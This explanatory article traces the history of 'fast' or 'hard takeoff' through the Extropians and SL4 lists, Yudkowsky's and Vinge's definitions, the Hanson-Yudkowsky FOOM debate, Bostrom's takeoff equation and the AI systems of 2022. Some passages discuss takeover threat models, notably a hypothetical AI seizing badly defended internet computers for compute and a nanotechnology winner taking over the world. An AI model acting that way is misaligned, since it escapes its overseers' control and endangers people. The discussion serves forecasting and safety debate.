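# Fast takeoff: where the term came from, how it spread, and what online AI communities expected in 2022

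## What takeoff means, who debated it and what AI systems appeared in 2022

In discussions of artificial intelligence (AI), takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. The starting point is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. The end point is superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best humans in almost every domain. A takeoff is fast if it is very short or abrupt, and slow if it is long or gradual. Many writers use "hard" and "soft" instead of "fast" and "slow", and "FOOM" is slang for a hard takeoff.

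Writers differ on how short a fast takeoff must be. *AI Takeoff*, a reference entry on LessWrong, a forum that has hosted much of this debate, defines a soft takeoff as lasting years or decades and a hard one as lasting minutes, days or months. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI risk, puts more emphasis on suddenness, which is different from speed. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, for example, predicts a "slow takeoff" that becomes extremely fast without any sudden jump. More formal definitions build on this distinction.

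In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI forecasting, imagines that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers who develop batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft. Cotra then asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, each calendar year would bring. On the fast view, AI that automates AI research becomes vastly superhuman within months, and then needs only months, weeks or days to produce technology that would have taken people centuries. On the slow view, the same feedback loop also requires automated physical production of everything AI runs on, so the change takes years. Cotra suspects that most people who doubt the danger expect no takeoff at all, with research going modestly faster at best.

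### Takeoff and timelines

A timeline is a forecast of when a given level of AI will arrive. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI advances after that. People often confuse the two, so the table below uses invented dates to show the difference.

| | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| AGI soon | AGI in January 2030, superintelligence by April 2030 | AGI in 2030, superintelligence in 2045 |
| AGI late | AGI in January 2070, superintelligence by April 2070 | AGI in 2070, superintelligence in 2085 |

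Two people who both expect AGI in 2030 may therefore disagree completely about 2031. Someone who expects a late, fast takeoff may foresee four fairly ordinary decades and then the whole change within a few months. Most of the numbers published in 2022 were timelines, and an early date for AGI is not evidence that its author expected a fast takeoff. Cotra observes that people with the very shortest timelines tend to mean a milder kind of AGI, and starting from that lower point makes the path to superintelligence look longer.

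Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, used the same two-by-two in a February 2023 essay, in a passage quoted in the LessWrong post *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*. He wrote that many people at OpenAI thought the safest of the four combinations was AGI arriving soon with a slow takeoff. One reason he gave was that short timelines leave less "compute overhang", meaning available computing power that a new method could use all at once. Readers of the post disagreed about this. One objected that if AGI came very soon, companies could still buy far more computing power than they were using, which would be a large overhang. Another defended Altman by imagining a ten-year delay, after which hardware might be so cheap that AGI could run on a small cluster or even a laptop.

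Contrary to Altman, Cotra thinks people who expect a slower takeoff should probably also expect AGI to arrive later. Takeoff speed and the arrival date of AGI are therefore different things that are probably linked, but informed people disagree even about the direction of the link. A takeoff's speed can also change along the way. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI said a slower takeoff would be easier to make safe, but it expected the last stages to go quickly even after a slow start.

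### Good's intelligence explosion

In his 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better ones, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

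The argument implies that machines will become more intelligent, but leaves open how quickly. The philosopher David Chalmers's version, which breaks the process into stages, makes this clear. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) used AI for human-level machines, AI+ for machines more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ for machines as far above that human as the human is above a mouse. His premises state that AI will lead to AI+ "soon after", and AI+ to AI++ "soon after" that. The debate over fast and slow takeoff is about how soon. To be cautious, Chalmers took "soon after" to mean within decades, though he thought "within years" was not unreasonable and noted that some would put the final step at days or less.

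Chalmers also distinguished Good's idea from a "speed explosion", in which machines get faster but not necessarily more intelligent. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of designers' work, and the designers are programs running on the newest computers. The first doubling after human equivalence takes two years, the next takes one, then six months, then three. The total, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, is four years, by which time speed would in theory be infinite. Chalmers notes that physics rules this out. The four-year total also depends on every doubling being shorter than the last. If making each generation of chips takes even three months, however fast the designers work, every doubling takes at least three months and speed never becomes infinite.

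Some early forecasts have already failed. According to Chalmers, Good predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a young writer on AI, predicted in 1996 that the singularity would come by 2021. The singularity is the hypothetical point at which superhuman intelligence makes change too fast or strange to foresee, though Chalmers uses the word more narrowly, for Good's explosion. Yudkowsky later marked his article obsolete. The failed forecasts count against the predicted timelines but provide very little evidence about how long a takeoff would last once it began.

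### The communities

Universities mostly ignored Good's idea. Chalmers found in 2010 that the discussion had taken place largely in internet forums, popular books and the workshops of the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky helped to found in 2000.

The earliest relevant forum was the Extropians mailing list of the 1990s, whose members hoped that technology would lift most limits on human life. Many of them were libertarians. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* quotes a Wikipedia list of notable members that includes the economist Robin Hanson, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Yudkowsky. In September 1998 Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) argued there about the singularity with Vernor Vinge, the novelist who had popularised the word. In *LIST: Singularitarians*, Yudkowsky (1999) praised the list's "concentrated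 future shock" but relayed a repeated complaint that members said too little about what to do now.

SL4, short for "Shock Level Four", was a narrower mailing list. According to the *Timeline of the rationality community*, its first email went out on 6 February 2000, and it covered superintelligent AI, transhumanism (enhancing human beings through technology) and risks to human survival. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky (2002) described it as a "topic focus" list, moderated to keep members on advanced questions. The AI sense of "takeoff" can be traced back to mailing lists of this period.

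Hanson started the blog Overcoming Bias in November 2006, with Yudkowsky and Bostrom among its contributors, and LessWrong grew out of it in 2009. LessWrong's stated subject is better reasoning, and it attracted programmers, amateur philosophers and, increasingly, professional AI safety researchers. According to the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum's entry on LessWrong, the site relaunched in late 2017 with new software and a full-time team, and activity then recovered. The EA Forum serves a movement of people who try to do the most good with limited money and time, many of whom rank AI among the largest risks to humanity.

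Reddit's r/singularity is open to anyone with an account. Its users were mostly technology enthusiasts writing under pseudonyms, so a thread there shows what some people wrote on a given day but does not represent a known population. Metaculus is a forecasting site where users, many of them hobbyists who enjoy being scored, enter probabilities or dates for future events. The site combines these into a community forecast.

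These groups overlap. Hanson, Bostrom and Yudkowsky appear on both the Extropians list and Overcoming Bias, and many people read both LessWrong and the EA Forum. Agreement about AI between users of those two sites in 2022 was therefore weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would have been.

### Hope, fear and doubt

People can expect fast progress without wanting it. Chalmers wrote that an intelligence explosion could cure all known diseases and end poverty, but could also end the human race or lead to an arms race of warring machines. Enthusiasts, common on the Extropians list and on r/singularity, expected fast change and looked forward to it. Yudkowsky and many on LessWrong came to expect it and fear it, because a machine that outgrows its makers within days leaves them no time to correct a mistake in its aims. LessWrong's entry on takeoff reports wide agreement that a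 hard takeoff should be avoided, and lists Vinge among those who thought a soft one safer.

Doubters disagreed with both camps, for separate reasons. Some thought AGI itself was remote. Chalmers took the singularity seriously but wrote in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, though he gave it better than even odds before 2100. Others accepted that AGI might be near but denied that anything explosive would follow. Many LessWrong users held this second view, so using the site is poor evidence that someone expected fast takeoff. In the comments under *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, a user called DragonGod dismissed Yudkowsky's version of fast takeoff as "grossly implausible", and another commenter gave fast takeoff a probability of 1 to 5 percent.

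### Transformers and scaling

Nearly all the AI that people argued about in 2022 came from one line of work on neural networks. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train a language model, engineers feed it text, have it predict the next token (a word or part of a word), and adjust the parameters to make the right token slightly more probable. They repeat this across much of the internet's text. The transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017, uses "attention" to make its predictions. For each token, it calculates how relevant the other available tokens are, then blends in information from them, weighted by relevance. It can process all the tokens of a training text at once, so it suits chips built for parallel calculation, which made very large models practical.

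A transformer is limited to a fixed amount of computation for each token it produces, so GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could not divide large numbers in a single step. But a model that writes out intermediate steps spreads the work over many tokens. In 2022 researchers got much better answers from existing models by adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt.

Scaling means improving a model by giving it more parameters, data and computation rather than a new design. GPT-3 was the major test of this approach, with more than 100 times the parameters of GPT-2 and much the same architecture. Two years later, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen recalled that people had at first scoffed at the waste, and judged that in 2022 "the curves have not bent".

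These curves plot a model's prediction error against its size, its training data or the computation used to train it. They roughly follow a power law, so each tenfold increase in one of these removes about the same fraction of the error that can still be removed. Progress is therefore steady and somewhat predictable, but each further step requires another tenfold increase. The curves describe only error, and nobody could tell from them which tasks a larger model would master. Branwen expected better-trained models to gain new capabilities but could not say which ones. He also called scaling a minority view among deep-learning researchers, many of whom were hostile to it.

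Scaling does not fit Good's argument well, because Good described machines designing machines, and in 2022 people were scaling AI by buying more chips. But AISafety.info points out that a hard takeoff does not require recursive self-improvement (AI doing the work that produces better AI). Yudkowsky came to think that ordinary improvement by human engineers might produce leaps big enough for a hard takeoff before AI began to improve itself.

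### The systems of 2022

| Date in 2022 | System | Maker | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 March | Chinchilla | DeepMind | Beat much larger language models by training on far more text |
| 4 April | PaLM | Google | Solved multi-step word problems and explained jokes, with 540 billion parameters |
| 6 April | DALL-E 2 | OpenAI | Made realistic pictures from written descriptions |
| 12 May | Gato | DeepMind | Chatted, captioned images, played video games and moved a robot arm with one network |
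| 22 August | Stable Diffusion | Stability AI and partners | Made pictures from text on an ordinary home computer, free to download |
| 30 November | ChatGPT | OpenAI | Let anyone converse with a language model on a free web page |

Chinchilla changed the approach to scaling language models. It had 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, and DeepMind trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens using roughly the same amount of compute. It performed better, which meant that most large models of the day had been trained on too little text for their size. A doubter could argue that the finite supply of good text would limit progress, while an optimist could reply that companies could get much better models without spending more.

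Gato drew attention because a single transformer, with one set of parameters, performed 604 tasks. It had only about 1.2 billion parameters, roughly 0.2 percent of PaLM's, partly because a large model would have been too slow to control a robot arm in real time. People who believed in scaling saw enormous room for growth, and Metaculus forecasts for AGI moved earlier soon afterwards. But DeepMind had trained Gato on those tasks, and it outperformed people on only some of them. The result showed that one network could hold many skills, but left open whether it could learn new ones easily.

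ChatGPT was technically a smaller step. In later notes to *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Branwen describes it as a somewhat improved version of OpenAI's InstructGPT with a more convenient web page. He had predicted in 2022 that the big companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to such models, and he later called this his most important wrong prediction. The launch set off what he calls a "Sputnik moment". Google merged its two AI laboratories and had DeepMind work on a rival, Gemini. By Branwen's account, that ended the work on Gato before anyone learned what a much larger version could do.

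## The mailing-list record of where the term came from

The idea of an abrupt transition to superhuman intelligence is older than the word "takeoff". *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) doesn't use the word, but it describes four ways such a transition might come about: computers might become superhumanly intelligent, large networks might "wake up" together with their users, people might become so closely linked to computers that the combination counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human intellect directly. Vinge said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He had a very quick change in mind, since he asked what would follow "a month or two (or a day or two)" later, and he thought it might surprise even the researchers who triggered it.

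By May 1998, members of the Extropians list were arguing about takeoff speed under other names. One member, Dan, contrasted a "spike", or "instantaneous" scenario, with a "swell", which would be rapid by historical standards but not instant. Dan's spike required people to amplify their intelligence with computers before anyone had solved the hard problems in the related sciences. The amplified intelligence would then find and remove its own limits. Dan had borrowed "spike" from a book by the Australian writer Damien Broderick. Broderick was uneasy about the new meaning and replied in *Spike or Swell* (1998) that he had meant only a memorable synonym for Vinge's singularity. He did not expect the change to happen overnight or even within a year, and he thought people looking ahead could not tell a swell from a spike.

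### The Extropians discussion of September 1998

Hanson thought conversations about the singularity wandered too much to test anything, so he organised a stricter one. According to *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen commented, Vinge replied, and on 6 September the discussion opened to everyone on the Extropians list for two weeks.

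The earliest use of "takeoff" found in this debate is in *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman* (Yudkowsky, 1998), posted on 12 September. Another participant, Hal Finney, had pointed out that in Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* the singularity seems to come from technology that links human minds, not from AI. Yudkowsky replied that enhancing human intelligence has "a relatively long takeoff time", which he said was convenient for novelists, but he expected the real singularity to come from AI.

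His reason was the number of steps in the feedback loop. Enhanced people develop better enhancement technology, which must then produce more enhanced people. The brain surgery Yudkowsky had in mind needed years of preparation and had to begin in infancy to be truly effective. A self-improving AI skips a step because it is both the designer and the thing being designed. If a round of improvement takes a generation (about 20 years) for humans and a week for a program, five rounds take a century for humans and 35 days for the program. Yudkowsky used "takeoff" in this message to mean a length of time, which every route to superhuman intelligence had.

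The earliest uses of "hard takeoff" and "soft takeoff" found so far are in a message from Vinge that Hanson forwarded to the list on 16 September. In *Singularity: Vinge responds*, Vinge (1998) sorted possible futures into three: no singularity (or none that people could recognise), a hard takeoff and a soft takeoff. He did not explain the terms or say how long either kind would last. He saw a "large variety of mechanisms" for each, not only AI. Vinge thought AI had a "high possibility" of a hard takeoff, while amplifying human intelligence with computers might develop slowly and then explode, perhaps out of research that the public thought irrelevant. He also mentioned *Metaman*, Gregory Stock's book about people and machines merging into a global organism, and thought such a merger would probably be a very gentle takeoff. Someone in the audience at a 1982 AI conference had suggested that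 it happened centuries ago.

Vinge then ranked the outcomes as if he were betting, though he called betting foolish. His first choice was a "very hard takeoff with fine-grained distribution." His second was no singularity at all, because programmers would never learn to manage the complexity of large software. Amplified human intelligence and *Metaman* tied for third. He did not list an AI built by a research project.

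Vinge seems to have used "fine-grained distribution" to mean a very large number of small, connected computers. *Nature, Bloody in Tooth and Claw?* (Vinge, 1996) had described a worldwide reasoning system with billions of nodes, many of them superhuman. The nodes would join to work on a very complex problem and then separate into smaller minds. Vinge had also suggested in his 1993 essay that, with computers embedded everywhere, human artefacts as a whole might seem to awaken suddenly. The hard takeoff he thought most likely in 1998 probably didn't centre on a single program.

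Vinge's message exasperated Hanson, who complained during Finney and colleagues' exchange on the list that Vinge seemed to mean by "singularity" only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". Vinge had dramatic opinions about how fast those changes would come, but they were not part of his concept. This helps explain why "takeoff" was useful, since people who agreed that a singularity was coming still needed a word for how quickly it would happen.

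A day later, Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Human AI to superhuman*, had not yet adopted Vinge's pair of terms and instead contrasted a "Strong Singularity" with a "Soft" one. He hypothesized that a mind with roughly five times human intelligence, either an AI or a person with an enhanced brain, would very quickly reach nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule) and then billions of times human intelligence. Nanotechnology mattered because it could quickly manufacture enormous computing power. He claimed that most people working on the relevant technologies agreed with him. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, asked whether they all meant the same thing by "strong singularity", and why he could find no coherent published analysis if so many agreed.

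### How fast the participants expected change to be

Hanson also attacked an argument that Yudkowsky had published elsewhere, a version of the speed explosion that Chalmers later described. He pointed out that the human population had tripled since 1930, but the time computers took to double in performance had not fallen to match. He also did not expect the doubling time to halve if the number of computer researchers doubled the following year.

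Yudkowsky replied that he had offered the calculation only to illustrate positive feedback. It left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and improvements in the quality of thought, all of which he expected to make the real process faster. This did not answer Hanson's objection that extra intellectual effort had not sped up progress in proportion. Another participant, Damien Sullivan, accepted that chips already helped engineers design better chips, but saw no reason for the result to be "explosive, as opposed to exponential". The doubling time stays constant under exponential growth, whereas it keeps shrinking in Yudkowsky's calculation.

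Yudkowsky thought that with computing power equal to a human brain's and a team on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he could build an AI with superhuman scientific ability within five years. He expected the singularity to follow "between one hour and one year later". The top of that range is 8,760 times the bottom, and he admitted that the estimate relied on an amateur's knowledge of the hardware. A year is also longer than LessWrong's current definition of a hard takeoff allows.

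### A hard takeoff through nanotechnology

In January 1999 another list member used "hard takeoff" for something quite different from a self-improving AI. Brown (1999), in *RE: Major Technologies*, described four scenarios for the next century. Three of them depended on the first "assembler" (a hypothetical machine that could build objects molecule by molecule) and on automated engineering (computers that could design complicated machines).

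In "The Hard Takeoff to Singularity", nanotechnology and automated engineering develop together, and computers fast enough to design advanced nanotechnology exist years before the first general-purpose assembler. Once the assembler arrives, almost every technology begins to improve as quickly as computers had. The first "Powers", a word from Vinge's fiction for superhuman beings, appear within a decade, possibly much sooner. In the soft takeoff, early nanotechnology is specialised and improves no faster than the computer industry, so it takes decades to mature. In both scenarios, a whole society works on enhancing intelligence.

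Brown described a separate scenario, "AI Transcendence", in which a superhuman AI decides the fate of humanity. He bet on the hard takeoff, with a side bet on AI Transcendence. Most later writers, however, would call his AI scenario a hard takeoff and might call his ten-year nanotechnology scenario a soft one.

Yudkowsky (1999) replied about an hour later, accepting the label without objection but disagreeing about the consequences. Brown had predicted chaos and probably war if automated engineering came well before nanotechnology, because the first nanotechnology would then be powerful at once. Yudkowsky thought that instant, very powerful nanotechnology would let the winner take over the world "without much fuss". He considered primitive nanotechnology more likely, and thought it would lead to wars fought with half-finished weapons. Both men discussed the speed of a takeoff in terms of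 who would control a new technology and whether rivals would have time to fight over it.

### Yudkowsky's two definitions of 2001

By 2001 Yudkowsky was using "hard takeoff" for the rise of a single mind. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a long proposal dated 15 June for building a benevolent AI, defines the term in its glossary as a mind going from human intelligence or below to vastly superhuman intelligence "over the course of days or hours". The Singularity Institute later reissued the document under its new name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, so the wording may not exactly match the June 2001 version.

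The glossary also treats a hard takeoff as a danger that programmers should prepare for. An AI is "Singularity-safed" if the immediate start of a hard takeoff would not automatically mean catastrophe. A mature AI could qualify by already having good enough aims, and a young AI by having a rule to slow down and ask for directions. Even a primitive self-improving program could have a "controlled ascent" feature, which saves the program's state and halts it if improvement suddenly accelerates. Programmers would have to install these protections before a takeoff began, since they might have no chance afterward.

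Seven weeks later, on 5 August, Yudkowsky (2001) gave the SL4 mailing list a different definition in *Milestones for GISAI*, which explained the steps towards a "seed AI", an AI designed to understand and improve itself. He wrote that in a hard takeoff the AI has begun improving itself without "significant additional human input" and does not stop until it has passed human intelligence by a significant margin.

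This definition sets no time limit. An AI that improved itself without help for ten years and ended far beyond people would meet the August definition but not the June one. If engineers took an AI from human to vastly superhuman ability in a weekend through their own work, it would meet only the June definition. Yudkowsky may have expected the two to occur together in practice, because a program that never has to wait for people can work as fast as its hardware allows. But evidence that an AI will meet one definition is not automatically evidence that it will meet the other.

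The August definition is also harder to apply while events are under way. An AI that has improved unaided for a week might still stall before it overtakes people, and that would not count as a hard takeoff. Observers would also have to decide how much human help counts as significant, which Yudkowsky did not specify.

He did warn against one misreading. A hard takeoff does not begin, by definition, when an AI starts to modify its own code. Douglas Lenat's earlier program Eurisko could already modify its own rules of thumb, including the ones that made the modifications, but it had no general intelligence. Yudkowsky divided the work ahead into three stages:

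1. The AI develops general intelligence, modifying itself without yet understanding what it is doing.
2. It uses general intelligence to understand and redesign itself, and rewrites itself in machine code.
3. Its skills, especially in design, rise to human level, or it gains more computing power, until the singularity.

He said a cautious forecaster should assume that humanlike intelligence will arrive only in the third stage of this sequence, after a great deal of work, while a designer concerned with safety should assume that a hard takeoff could begin in the second stage or even the first. He guessed that a hard takeoff would come after the AI could think in a humanlike way but well before it matched people overall. He thought he knew methods that should be sufficient to cause one, but he didn't know whether all of them were necessary, so he could not promise that an incomplete AI was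 safe.

Yudkowsky was thinking about self-improving programs before he used the word "takeoff" for them. In a message of 10 September, *Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, Hanson (1998) quotes Yudkowsky's prediction that a seed AI would advance through "a series of sharp snaps and bottlenecks". He expected progress to be either easy or very hard. In those terms, the August 2001 definition describes the point after which the AI can get through any remaining bottleneck without its programmers.

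### Vinge's 2005 definitions

Yudkowsky had narrowed the term to a self-improving program, but in September 2005 Vinge's *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (Vinge, 2005) defined soft and hard takeoff by duration. A soft takeoff takes years, and people may disagree about exactly when it began and ended. A hard takeoff takes a very short time, "perhaps less than 100 hours", and has no obvious precursors.

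The talk still listed AI, the internet, fine-grained distributed systems and the amplification of human intelligence as possible routes. Vinge's example of a hard takeoff was Greg Bear's story "Blood Music", in which a biologist's engineered cells become intelligent. The table compares the meanings "hard takeoff" had by then.

| Date | Author | What takes off | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
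| September 1998 | Vinge | Any route to superhuman intelligence, most likely a distributed network | Not stated |
| January 1999 | Brown | A society with nanotechnology and automated engineering | Less than a decade |
| June 2001 | Yudkowsky | A single mind | Days or hours |
| August 2001 | Yudkowsky | An AI that improves itself without significant human help | Not stated |
| September 2005 | Vinge | Any route to superhuman intelligence | Perhaps under 100 hours |

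Vinge called a hard takeoff "a Very Bad Thing" largely because it would leave people no chance to plan. He compared its warning signs to those of an avalanche or an earthquake. It might begin as a side effect of an innocent experiment, or as the climax of an arms race. He hoped that amplifying human intelligence would help researchers keep up with events, even if it did not slow those events down. His friend Mike Gannis objected that people carry millions of years of violent evolutionary history, so machines designed from scratch might be less destructive than enhanced humans. Vinge accepted the point and recommended public research that would spread the benefits to as many people as possible.

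He also still thought there might be no singularity. One possibility was that software's effectiveness grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each tenfold increase in hardware would then add the same fixed amount to what software could do. Even if hardware kept doubling on schedule, software would improve at a steady rate, with no runaway growth.

### Who coined the term

daveshap, in *AI Slow vs. Fast Takeoff, Defined*, claims that Yudkowsky coined "fast takeoff" in the early 2000s and that it originally meant a change over days or even hours. The post cites no source, and the dates do not support it. Vinge was using "hard takeoff" in September 1998, two years and nine months before Yudkowsky's glossary. Yudkowsky's claim to the word "takeoff" itself is better, since his remark about "takeoff time" came four days before Hanson forwarded Vinge's message. But that remark was also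 from 1998, and it did not distinguish hard takeoffs from soft ones. The origin story probably confuses coining the term with defining it, because "days or hours" is very close to Yudkowsky's definition of June 2001.

The vocabulary site Envisioning instead credits Vinge, listing "Fast Takeoff" with the date 1998 on its page *Vernor Vinge*. This fits the evidence better, except that Vinge wrote "hard" rather than "fast". In a 2008 interview that Orban published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, Vinge spoke of "what I call a hard take-off", again lasting about a hundred hours, and said that most of his friends thought it terribly unlikely. "What I call" suggests that he regarded the term as his own, but it does not prove that he was the first to use it. He had not explained the term in 1998, either because the metaphor was obvious or because his readers already knew it. The Extropians list was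 active before September 1998, so an earlier example may still turn up.

The origin of "fast takeoff" is less certain. No dated example is known from 1998 to 2005, although Yudkowsky's "very fast trajectory" of September 1998 is close. "Hard" was still the usual word in 2008. That March the blogger Brad Templeton, writing as brad in *Better word than "singularity"*, noted that students of the subject regularly spoke of hard and soft takeoffs. He proposed replacing "singularity" with "The Takeoff" because people with mathematical training found the older word misleading. The debate that Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues held later that year includes a chapter called "Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff". Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* classified takeoffs as slow, moderate or fast.

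## The arguments for and against a fast takeoff and the definitions they produced

Yudkowsky and Hanson had the first long public argument over whether to expect a hard takeoff in late 2008, on Overcoming Bias. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and includes a transcript of their in-person debate from 2011.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson in 2008

Yudkowsky expected "a fast, local increase in capability", a phrase that *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes from the book. "Fast" meant weeks or hours rather than years or decades. "Local" meant it would happen inside one AI, which would become far smarter than anything else around. That AI could then quickly produce technology that people would need decades to develop.

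Yudkowsky's main reason for expecting a fast takeoff was feedback. An investor who puts $100 into a bond at 10 percent and spends the interest will have received $500 in interest after 50 years, but reinvesting it would turn the $100 into about $11,700. Scientists already reinvest in a sense, because they build on earlier knowledge, but their brains are much the same as their ancestors' were. An AI that redesigned itself would also improve its own ability to make discoveries. Yudkowsky thought a loop like this would either peter out, because each improvement led to too few others, or accelerate rapidly, which he called going "FOOM". A gentle takeoff would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate, which he thought unlikely.

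He expected the real jump to come when AI could do AI theory the way human researchers do. The AI would have to be able to rewrite the field's standard textbook, not just its own code. In his 2001 definition for the SL4 list, he had not said which skill would start the process.

A sudden gain in computing power could also set off a fast takeoff. Yudkowsky imagined an AI running on a thousand processors, with enough ideas for improving itself to keep it busy for 50 years. The AI then takes over badly defended computers across the internet, or rents some, which gives it perhaps 10,000 times as much computing power. Even if that makes it only ten times faster at improving itself, the 50 years of work would take five. Five years would still be a soft takeoff by LessWrong's definition, so the example also depends on each improvement speeding up the next, now that each one applies to 10,000 times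 as much hardware.

Yudkowsky also drew some support from evolution. Human brains have about four times the volume of chimpanzee brains, yet four chimpanzees can't do the work of one person. A few late changes may have turned a fairly capable brain into one that could do science. He called this only a light suggestion, since the two species split long enough ago for many changes to accumulate.

Yudkowsky also said that nobody could calculate the course of a hard takeoff. A blog reader asked how he could then rule out a moderate-speed takeoff. Yudkowsky replied that predicting an asteroid's exact path is a different problem from estimating the size of the gap it must pass through to hit the Earth. This reply assumes that moderate speeds make up a small part of the plausible range. In the simplest equation for compound growth, the rate can be anything from 1 percent a year to 1,000 percent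 a day, and the equation doesn't make the middle of that range less likely than the ends. Only evidence about AI could show that moderate speeds were unlikely, and there was very little in 2008.

Hanson objected mainly to the word "local". He opened the debate with an imaginary company, UberTool, that has found a set of tools that help improve one another. It keeps the improvements to itself, uses them to make better tools, and plans to emerge only when its costs are low enough to take over most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of success. Tools have always helped people make better tools, but by his count no more than three bursts of mutual improvement had ever substantially changed the world's economic growth rate.

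The closest real case Hanson knew was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. Engelbart had understood the right technology years before almost anyone else, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Its tools had apparently not made it radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are rarely enough, and that most tools also need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users.

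One failed team is weak evidence. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's project lacked "recursivity", meaning that too little of its output fed back quickly into its ability to produce more. He thought human brains had taken over the world because they had this feedback. Hanson wasn't sure he understood the idea, and he saw no reason to expect AI projects to build up advantages faster than human teams with good tools.

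Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far the winner of a technological race gets ahead. The lead tends to be larger when quality depends on a few crucial choices, and smaller when competitors can copy each other or need each other's products. The form of life now on Earth seems to have eliminated every rival, but farming and industry gave their pioneers much smaller leads, which Hanson attributed to information leaking more easily by then. Yudkowsky agreed that all these conditions mattered, so they disagreed about which would hold for AI.

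Hanson still doubted local intelligence explosions years later. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, reproduces Hanson's description of the scenario, which starts with a small team, a tiny share of the world's resources and one big innovation in AI software. In *How different AGI software*, a post on his blog, Hanson says he would be moved by a formal dataset of software projects in which some AI programs improve in unusually large lumps. He puts the chance of a local foom above zero.

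Hanson nevertheless argued that AI could make the world economy double within months, according to *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a LessWrong guide to the rival meanings. An economy that doubled every three months would be 16 times as large after a year. He expected many projects and firms to share in that growth, with no single AI outgrowing the rest.

### Bostrom's durations and equation

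Bostrom's 2014 book classified takeoffs by length and introduced a simple equation. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, summarises both. In a fast takeoff, AI goes from human level to radical superintelligence in minutes to days. A moderate takeoff takes months or years, and a slow one takes decades or centuries. A three-week takeoff falls between fast and moderate, though Yudkowsky would have called it fast.

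The equation is:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that people and machines put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The rate of improvement equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance.

Suppose human-level intelligence is 1, superintelligence is 100, and intelligence at first rises at a rate of 1 a year. These numbers are arbitrary because nobody has such a scale for AI. In the table, *I* is the system's current intelligence.

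| Case | Optimization power | Recalcitrance | Rate per year | Time from 1 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant effort | 1 | 1 | 1 | 99 years |
| Effort grows with ability | *I* | 1 | *I* | 4.6 years |
| Effort grows and recalcitrance falls | *I* | 1/*I* | *I*² | 361 days |
| Effort grows but recalcitrance rises equally | *I* | *I* | 1 | 99 years |

If effort grows with the system's ability and recalcitrance stays constant, going from 1 to 100 takes less than five years instead of 99. If recalcitrance grows in proportion to ability, it still takes 99 years. If recalcitrance falls as the system improves, most of the progress comes at the end. The system takes 329 days to go from 1 to 10, then 33 more to go from 10 to 100.

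An observer would have trouble telling these cases apart early on. After six months, intelligence is 1.5 with constant effort, 1.65 with growing effort, and 2 with growing effort and falling recalcitrance. None of these takeoffs is fast by Bostrom's definition. For a takeoff to take only days, the AI must already be improving very quickly when it reaches human level. If the initial rate were 100 times higher, the 361 days would become less than four.

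Bostrom expected effort to increase in two stages. When AI reached human level, its success would attract money and researchers. After a later point he called "crossover", the system would do most of the work of improving itself, so effort would grow with its ability. He also gave reasons why recalcitrance might be low. Programmers might lack only one key insight, a human-level AI might learn a great deal by quickly reading the internet, and its owners might scale it up by buying more hardware. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff looked likely, though he did not exclude a slow one.

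*Superintelligence 6* finds the argument unconvincing. It divides the argument into ten steps and considers the fifth the most controversial. According to that step, if effort is high relative to recalcitrance before crossover, either growth becomes explosive anyway or crossover is close. Critics doubt both possibilities, because many technologies attract a surge of interest without growing explosively, and a project may be very far from producing most of what it needs to improve itself.

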